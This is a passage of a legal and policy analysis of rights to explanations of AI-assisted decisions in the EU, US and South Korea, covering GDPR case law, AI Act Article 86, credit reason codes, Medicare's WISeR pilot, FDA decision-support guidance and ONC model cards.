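Dun & Bradstreet had refused to tell CK more because it considered the details a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a commercial model could easily qualify. Under the GDPR's recitals, access to data should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead to a refusal of all information.

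The Court of Justice held that a controller that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the national court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of a balancing that must be done case by case.

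The procedure works best when the controller itself holds the secret. In both credit cases, the company that refused to explain the score had also calculated it. A hospital usually buys its model and may know no more about the weights than the patient does. Data protection authorities can demand the information they need from controllers and from processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, so they may be able to get it from the vendor. A hospital that wants to answer patients without waiting for an investigation would do better to have the purchase contract require the vendor to supply the necessary information.

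### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original wording, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it through a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that changed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states resisted that part of the plan. A compromise text from April 2026 keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A company could rely on the exception even if automated processing was not the only way to reach the decision. An insurer, for example, could automate underwriting that its staff could do. In Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's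 *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could start only once Parliament had agreed its own position. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

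The reform would also clarify when an organisation may treat an access request as excessive because the person making it has an abusive intention. This could matter just as much to patients, because the right to an explanation under Article 15 depends on such requests. A patient preparing a lawsuit would want to be sure that hers did not count as abusive.

### Article 86, condition by condition

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no right to an explanation. AlgoSoc recounts that the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce wrong decisions, and transparency and traceability to secure redress for the rest. The consumer organisation BEUC was among those who pressed for the right that became Article 86. On the wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if:

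- the deployer has taken a decision about her on the basis of an AI system's output
- the system is high-risk and appears in Annex III, outside the area of critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way
- she considers that this has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights

Unlike the GDPR, the article does not limit the right to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a caseworker who considers a score before deciding has still acted on the basis of the output. AlgoSoc infers from the duty to explain the system's role that the article covers systems ranging from those that only advise to those that fully determine the decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article contains no such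 limit.

The last condition is also broad because it depends on what the person considers adverse. A deployer therefore cannot refuse an explanation merely because it believes the decision was good for her.

Annex III limits the right much more tightly, partly because some providers can declare that their own systems are not high-risk. A person affected by such a system would then have no right under Article 86, and would probably not know about the declaration. Article 80, in Osborne Clarke's text of the act, allows a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the act) to re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

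A person whose request succeeds receives "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This may be less than the GDPR provides, because Article 86, unlike the GDPR, does not mention the logic involved. For example, a benefits office might reply that software rated the applicant's care needs as moderate, that a caseworker compared this rating with her doctor's report, and that moderate needs fall below the threshold. The applicant would learn a good deal about the decision, but not why the software rated her needs as moderate.

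BEUC wants a fuller explanation and argues that *Dun & Bradstreet* should guide the reading of Article 86, since both concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful". On this reading, the explanation should be good enough for people to recognise a breach of their rights and act on it. Recital 171 of the act supports this by describing the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. The difference in wording is a reason not to apply the whole ruling to Article 86. But if a score was the main reason for a refusal, an explanation that left out what produced the score would hardly be meaningful.

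The act gives a person few ways to use an explanation. It has no equivalent of the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work but need not reopen the individual case. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply. BEUC has asked for guidelines under which a deployer that refuses an explanation must give reasons by a short, fixed deadline.

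Two further paragraphs narrow the right. Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with it. Article 86(3) makes the right a fallback that applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. BEUC reads this as excluding Article 86 whenever the GDPR's explanation applies. The phrase "to the extent" is better read as letting the person use Article 86 for whatever the GDPR leaves out, such as what a human reviewer added to an automated score. A duty to give reasons that exists only in national law does not displace Article 86.

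### A patient, a caller, an applicant and an insurance buyer

Suppose software marks a patient's lung scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a year later it turns out both missed a tumour. Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation, however badly the error harmed her, because the software is a medical device and is high-risk only through Annex I.

The GDPR may not help her much either, because a radiologist looked at the scan. She could invoke *SCHUFA* and argue that he drew so strongly on the software that its output was in effect the decision, but she would need evidence of how he worked, such as how many scans he confirmed in an hour. Her case would be stronger if the hospital had let the software clear scans without a radiologist, because Article 22 would then apply much more clearly. So adding a doctor, which is supposed to protect her, can deprive her of the explanation.

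The patient can still ask for her data. In *FT* (C-307/22, 2023), a dispute over dental records, the Court of Justice held that a patient is entitled to a free first copy of her records even if she wants it for a claim against the dentist. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court also treated a profile that a company had generated about someone as data that person can access. By the same reasoning, the patient should be able to obtain the software's output on her scan if the hospital kept it, but she would not learn why the software produced that output.

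In France, a 2021 law requires health professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning to make sure the patient knows about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. Developers must make the device's workings explainable to its users, but have no such duty to patients. Germany's civil code requires clinicians to explain diagnosis and treatment in terms the patient can understand, and gives her access to her complete file. Under these rules, a patient can learn that the hospital used AI and what the doctor concluded, but neither law expressly entitles her to an explanation of the model's output.

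A man who calls an ambulance is in a better position on paper, because Annex III covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch. If the software ranked his call low and the ambulance came late, he could ask the service for an explanation under Article 86, assuming that the delay affected him significantly. He would keep this right even if the triage software was also a medical device, because the system would still appear in Annex III. If the dispatcher just followed the ranking, the caller might also have the GDPR right, and Article 86 would cover only what the GDPR right did not. Either way, the explanation would come long after the emergency, but it could help him show, for example, that the software had misclassified chest pain.

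Article 86 is most useful when an authority refuses someone a public health benefit. Such a refusal plainly has legal effects, and Annex III covers the software that assesses eligibility. Officials often make the final decision, which can put it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. AlgoSoc gives benefit decisions as an example of the gap that Article 86 could fill. It also mentions fraud detection, where an algorithm picks out suspects for officials to investigate. Governments may well want to use the exceptions in Article 86(2) for fraud detection.

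A buyer of health insurance, which Annex III also covers, could have both rights. If an underwriter sets the premium with the help of a score, the buyer can request an explanation under Article 86. If a website calculates the premium without an employee reviewing it, and the price affects her significantly, the GDPR applies. She can then demand the kind of explanation that CK won, such as how much lower the premium would have been without her asthma. The insurer may object that its pricing model is a trade secret, but it would have to show the protected information to an authority or a court. Of the four, she is the most likely to learn something about the model itself.

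### When Article 86 takes effect

On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The Omnibus kept that date and postponed only certain obligations and categories of system, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes. The postponed parts include Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the Omnibus did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date for the article.

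The right depends on the system being high-risk. But Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and will apply to them only from 2 December 2027.

A person seeking an explanation today could argue that the list in Annex III makes sense without Article 6, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. She could add that late technical standards, a main reason for the delay, do not prevent a benefits office from explaining its own decision. The deployer would reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Those rules also contain the exceptions that exclude some listed systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes December 2027 as the application date for the high-risk systems themselves, which fits the deployer's view.

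The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) gives the deployer an even stronger argument against having to explain a decision. Every Annex III system in use today can benefit from the exemption, which makes no exception for Article 86. The right to an explanation is therefore probably unusable before December 2027.

Under the same exemption, an insurer that keeps an old pricing model unchanged might still owe its customers no explanation under Article 86 in 2029 or later. For systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030, so the applicant for a health benefit may have to wait until then.

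No court or authority appears to have ruled on the timing, and a case brought now might be decided too late to matter. The Vienna court referred its questions about CK's phone contract in February 2022 and received the answer three years later, partly because the Court of Justice paused the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*.

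## How other laws and voluntary frameworks word the duty to explain

US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. Newer laws set different requirements. South Korea requires companies to explain a system's main criteria, and California requires a qualified person to make the decision. Voluntary frameworks use broad wording to call for explanations and let each organisation decide what to provide.

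### Specific reasons for a refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her a statement of reasons or tell her she can ask for one. The statement is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons and does not allow the lender to say only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. She can sue a lender that breaks these rules, and a court can add punitive damages of up to $10,000.

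Lenders usually meet the duty with reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "too many recent applications for credit". Many credit models are scorecards that award points for each factor, and the official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick reasons from them. Both use the same subtraction:

shortfall = average points for a factor − the applicant's points for that factor

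The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls, and the commentary advises against listing more than four. The average can come from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and a woman scores 140:

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
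| Payment history | 70 | 80 | 10 | 120 | 50 |
| Existing debt | 40 | 75 | 35 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |

The rejected applicant's main problem is debt if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, but payment history if it compares her with everyone. Both answers are lawful and correct, but she might try to fix different things depending on which one she gets.

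A black-box model has no points to subtract, so a lender can instead use feature attribution to divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs, then translate the largest negative shares into reason codes. The lender usually has to group related inputs first, because a model might use twenty measures of late payment, each with a share too small to make the list, even when late payment was the main reason for the refusal. The commentary accepts other methods for scoring systems if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but that is hard to check without a scorecard to compare with.

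The commentary also requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, and a lender that sent plausible but unfaithful codes would breach it. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, whereas the GDPR entitled CK to a fuller explanation.

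### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that ticked the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real reason was something else, such as where the applicant shopped.

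Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn with it. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's policy was to reissue guidance, even if it was lawful, only when necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

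The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or the official commentary. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused an applicant still owes her specific and accurate reasons, and it is difficult to see how a court could find an exception for opaque models in that wording. But lenders no longer have a clear warning that the bureau would enforce the rule this way, and applicants may have to argue for themselves that it covers opaque models.

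### Criteria, as far as technically possible

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties concern "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices and systems that make significant judgements about people, as in loan screening and hiring. Article 34 requires companies that supply such AI or offer services with it to have a plan for explaining, "to the extent technically feasible", the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. Article 3 states as a general principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

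This wording lets the supplier of a black-box model argue that nobody can state the main criteria of a network with millions of weights. The CFPB refused lenders that defence in its circular, and the Court of Justice refused it to CK's credit agency. An affected person could reply, as a patient's lawyer might under the EU AI Act, that attribution methods are widely available. But accepting that reply would encourage companies to supply whatever is easiest to compute, and Article 34 does not expressly require the result to be faithful.

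A company would clearly fail the duty if it had no plan at all. Even then, the government would normally have to order the company to fix the problem first, and could fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring the order. The ministry in charge also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. People who want an explanation of their own case may do better under Korea's data protection law, which since March 2024 has let them request one for fully automated decisions.

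Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have extended something like the credit rule to healthcare, insurance, employment and other areas. A company that used AI in an adverse decision would have had to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" and how much the system contributed. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027. It requires a plain-language description of an adverse decision and of the technology's role in it, and lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review. This description requirement is closer to Article 86 of the EU AI Act than to Regulation B, because a company could arguably describe the software's role without naming the inputs that counted against someone.

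### A human decision instead of an explanation

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software in deciding whether treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software must not rely solely on group data, and state regulators can inspect it. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska have since passed related laws.

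SB 1120 does not require anyone to explain the model. An older provision of California law requires the insurer to give the clinical reasons for a refusal and describe the criteria it used, but these are the reviewer's reasons. An insurer violates SB 1120 if software refuses a treatment by itself. The outcome is less clear if a physician approves the software's refusals in batches without opening the files. The physician would not have met the law's requirement to consider the patient's history, but the refusal letter would not show this.

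### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since January 2026, the US government has been testing this kind of rule on a large scale in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone, but the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model introduced this requirement in six states for services including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to review the requests. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", or refusal. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, likewise says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that software can approve a request but cannot refuse one.

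The contractors earn a share of the savings when their reviews prevent a payment. They lose that money if a patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores also reduce their pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that this reduction is only 5–10%. EFF also cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. A reviewer who works for the contractor therefore has two reasons to accept a refusal the AI recommends.

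The best-known figures on human review come from Texas. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. So of every 38 requests not approved at first, 22 (58%) were approved later. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on AI in hospitals, concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve.

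That conclusion may be too strong. If the software can only approve, it didn't refuse the other 38 requests, so there were no refusals to reverse. It may have appropriately passed them on because they were borderline or incomplete. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also describes the 62% as approvals on "first submission", so some of the later approvals may have followed a resubmission with better paperwork. The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, expected approval rates to rise as doctors became familiar with the documentation. The figures show that the first result was a poor guide to the final one, but not how often a clinician disagreed with the software about the same file.

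EFF's October 2026 release does not appear to settle this. Cohen and Guariglia announced more than 800 new pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (2026). EFF's inventory lists letters from CMS to four of the six contractors, the contractors' replies, applications and contracts, but no count of how often clinicians changed a result.

Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the contractor had three days to decide. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. CMS asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". The contractors that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and Arizona's said the problems had not affected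 clinical review.

CMS could find all of this from dates, copies of letters, complaints and counts of refusals, without knowing how the software worked. Earlier records that EFF obtained showed that two contractors had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix had refused more than it approved. An attribution for each case would not have exposed the backlog or helped a patient who never received a letter.

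But counts can mislead when nobody knows what the software did. Before the launch, Ohio's contractor told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its system was ready. A high approval rate there would have reflected unfinished software, but could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a lenient model. The records also can't establish whether Virtix's refusals were wrong. To find out, someone would have to reread a sample of the files against Medicare's criteria, ideally without seeing the first decision. CMS says that it audits decisions in this way for accuracy, and those results would be more useful than the Texas percentages.

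The rule also depends on conditions that are hard for outsiders to see. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) lists among EFF's concerns whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. A report from the Office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, quotes a health system whose physicians were shocked when familiar treatments were refused "with no explanation". A sentence naming the unmet criterion would have helped those physicians, and a human reviewer should be able to write one without understanding the model.

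Some patients may be affected without any refusal. Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If some doctors stopped requesting authorization, the duties to provide a reviewer and a reason did not apply to their patients, because both begin with a request.

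### Voluntary principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework uses "explainable" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretable" for what the output means to the person using it. It also recommends that the model be "explained, validated, and documented". A hospital that could not say what its sepsis score meant would fall short of this recommendation, but NIST would not penalise it.

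NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is more exact. A system should:

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- make them understandable to the people they are meant for
- ensure that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output"
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output

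The third principle requires faithfulness in more direct terms than any of the laws above. A vendor that displayed attributions without testing them against its model would have no basis for claiming to meet it. The fourth principle has little to do with explanation in the usual sense. Duke's sepsis tool would fail it if staff ignored the fact sheet's warning about intensive care.

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. In them, it asks for plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", a qualifier that makes the duty almost impossible to breach. It also asks for information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them, which a decision letter that gives no reasons would not provide.

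Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health, systems should be explainable "to the extent possible" and in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation. A hospital would not meet this standard if it gave a patient the same heat map as her radiologist without explaining it.

Nobody can sue over voluntary frameworks alone, but laws and contracts sometimes give them legal force. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 protects some companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with a NIST profile or a similar framework. A purchase contract can make a principle binding by including it as a term.

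### One refused claim under each rule

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's back injection because its criteria require patients to try physiotherapy first. She had tried it, but the insurer's software failed to read a scanned letter from her physiotherapist, and the clinician who signed the refusal never opened the letter.

If a rule like Regulation B applied to health claims, the insurer would have to name the principal reason. If it wrote "no record of physiotherapy", her doctor could send the letter again and probably win. But the insurer could also meet the requirement by writing "treatment history", and her doctor would have to guess the rest.

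Under Korea's wording, she might learn that the software considers diagnosis, scans and earlier treatment. She would know to check these three factors, but not which one had caused the problem.

In California, the clinician has arguably broken the law by ignoring part of the patient's history. She can't easily find this out, because SB 1120 does not entitle her to a record of which files he opened. Her best chance is the older duty to give clinical reasons, since those reasons should mention the missing physiotherapy. If he had read the letter, he could have approved the injection, and she would not have needed an explanation.

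An insurer that followed NIST's principles would want its explanation to show that the software had found no record of physiotherapy. The principles are voluntary, so the patient could not require the insurer to follow them.

All of this assumes a mistake in her own file. If the software undervalued physiotherapy that patients did at home, and busy reviewers agreed with it, thousands of people could receive specific, accurate reasons and see nothing odd in them. An audit of refused claims or a run of successful appeals would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

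## What vendors of clinical AI tools must tell hospitals

In the United States, a vendor can keep some clinical AI tools out of medical device regulation by explaining them well enough. Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, this software is not a medical device if a professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and it meets three other criteria. If it is a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and the vendor usually needs the agency's permission to sell it.

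### Which decision support counts as a device

The agency explains how it reads the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026. Decision support escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single lab result or a clinical guideline.
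- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads scans is therefore a device however well the vendor explains it. For other tools, a lot depends on the last criterion. To meet it, FDA recommends that vendors tell users:

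- what the tool is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter
- in plain language, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- for each patient, the relevant facts of the case, including any data that are missing or look wrong

FDA wants this information even if the software is complex or proprietary. It accepts other approaches, as long as the professional can still review the basis for the recommendation.

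In one of the agency's examples, a tool suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to published guidelines. It passes because it shows the doctor which criteria the patient meets and what data are missing. In another, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The vendor describes the tool's purpose and users clearly, and the doctor has plenty of time. The tool still fails, because the vendor has not adequately disclosed the inputs or shown that it tested the algorithm on independent data, and the doctor cannot find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

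That last objection comes close to requiring reasons for individual outputs. A vendor could try to answer it by adding feature attributions, but the guidance doesn't discuss whether these have to be faithful. The wording of the law suggests they should be, because a doctor who reads an unfaithful attribution is not reviewing the basis for the recommendation. But the vendor decides whether its tool meets the criteria, and the FDA does not check before the tool goes on sale. The agency could disagree later and treat the tool as an unauthorised device.

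### How time pressure counts

FDA thinks a tool for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. FDA would not enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules would apply if the same tool predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

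In its guidance, the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device. Under that guidance, the Nevada hospital's tool would also be a device, even if it explained each alert perfectly. But the guidance is not binding, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance.

The previous guidance, from September 2022, excluded fewer tools from oversight. Under it, a risk score for a particular disease was too specific to count as a "recommendation", so the software was a device. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements when software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Its examples include several long-term risk scores.

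The agency also moved its discussion of time pressure to the criterion on independent review; in 2022 it was mainly under the criterion on recommendations. Vendors were asked in 2022 to summarize the algorithm's logic or methods, but the agency now asks them to describe its "general approach", which may include the logic or methods. It also warns against overloading users with information. More tools can now reach hospitals with the vendor's explanation as the main safeguard, and that explanation can be less detailed.

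### What device makers disclose instead

The maker of an AI device must satisfy FDA, usually by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and must supply labelling that covers the device's purpose, how to use it, and relevant hazards and precautions. In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA suggested adding a model card, a short summary of how a model was built and how well it works. The maker does not have to let a doctor review the basis for each output. US law therefore accepts either evidence checked by a regulator or an explanation the doctor can check, and seldom requires both.

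Hospitals can read some of the evidence in the summaries that FDA publishes for the devices it authorises. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on their reporting of 17 items, such as the source of the training data and the device's accuracy, and found an average score of 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. The average score rose by less than one point after FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

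Lin and colleagues' *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found similar gaps in the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. About 95% lacked demographic information, so a hospital could not tell whether the test patients resembled its own. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the device detects. Three devices had data on patient outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,450 AI devices had been authorised by the end of 2025 and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them.

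A figure missing from a summary may still be in the full application, which FDA reviewers can see but the public can't. A large hospital might also get it from the vendor under a confidentiality agreement. But a hospital that wants to compare five products before contacting any vendor has little information to use.

Public information about these tools is also limited in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) examined 14 radiology products with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. All were in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. It scored each product on 55 questions, using information from vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Some of the biggest gaps were in information about training data and the limits of safe use. Article 13 of the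 EU AI Act would require vendors to give hospitals some of this information in the product's instructions, but not to publish all of it.

### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

Many US hospitals get predictive tools as part of their electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited by ONC (2025), 96% of hospitals had it. Certification therefore gave ONC a way to set requirements for tools that FDA did not review.

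It used this influence in a rule known as HTI-1, which ONC (2024) published in January of that year. The rule covered predictive tools, meaning those that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce an output such as a risk score. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. These covered:

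- who developed the tool, who paid for it and what its output means
- its intended use, users, patients and role in decisions
- uses to avoid, known risks and limitations
- how the developers selected the training data, and how well those data represented the intended patients
- what they did to make the tool fair
- how anyone had tested it on data from elsewhere, and who did so
- how accurate and fair it was in testing, and any studies of its effect on patients
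- how the developers would monitor, update and correct it

The descriptions had to be in plain language and available to users on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

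Duke's Model Facts sheet for Sepsis Watch is a voluntary version of the same idea. Like that sheet, the source attributes described a tool in general and did not explain a particular patient's score. The rule listed 31 attributes, but for several of them, including all those on external validation (testing a model on patients from other places or times), developers could state that no information was available. They had to disclose whether the tool used certain inputs, such as race, age or housing, but did not have to list all the others.

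### Why ONC removed them

The requirement will have lasted less than two years. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists both the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks among the deleted provisions. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December. A few other changes in the rule take effect on 1 January 2027.

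ONC says HTI-5 will reduce burdens on developers, give them more time for their customers' needs and increase competition. When it proposed dropping the model cards, it also cited their lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department estimates that all the changes in HTI-5 combined will save $1.55 billion.

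A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some objected that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and check the tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) noted in its comment letter that ONC had introduced the requirement in response to the spread of tools trained on health records. ONC did not change its mind about the cards, although it did on other points. It had proposed to delete 34 of its 60 certification criteria and eventually deleted 14. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the companies that had to supply the cards, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

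The commenters have the better argument about who reads model cards. A nurse who ignores a model card may still benefit if the hospital's safety committee read it before buying the tool. How often clinicians opened the cards is a poor measure of that benefit. It would be more relevant to know whether committees rejected, restricted or retested tools because of what they read.

ONC's argument that FDA is responsible for safety is sound for sepsis alerts and software that reads scans, at least if FDA enforces its own guidance. The argument is weaker for tools that aren't regulated as devices. To stay outside device regulation, a vendor is supposed to explain the tool's purpose, data and validation, and much of that information was on the card. Certification gave someone a reason to check that the information existed. Without certification, a hospital may not learn that a vendor's explanation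 is inadequate until it asks for one.

### The nondiscrimination rule

The nondiscrimination rule ONC relies on comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to healthcare organisations that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify which of their decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

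This duty falls on the hospital, which often doesn't know what is in the model. The source attributes listed several of these inputs and any fairness tests. After December, a hospital will still have to look for the same information, but certification will no longer require its software vendor to supply it. What counts as a reasonable effort may then depend on whether the hospital asked the vendor and what it did if the vendor refused to answer.

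The rule also covers only discrimination. A sepsis tool that misses two thirds of patients in every group could comply with it perfectly well.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells health record software to many of the largest US hospitals, and its sepsis model came with that software. Epic trained the first version, a form of logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It calculated a new score every 15 minutes. Epic treated the details as proprietary, but told customers that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83.

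AUC measures how well a model ranks patients:

AUC = probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model always ranks a sick patient above one who isn't sick. Epic's figures suggested that its model was useful but imperfect.

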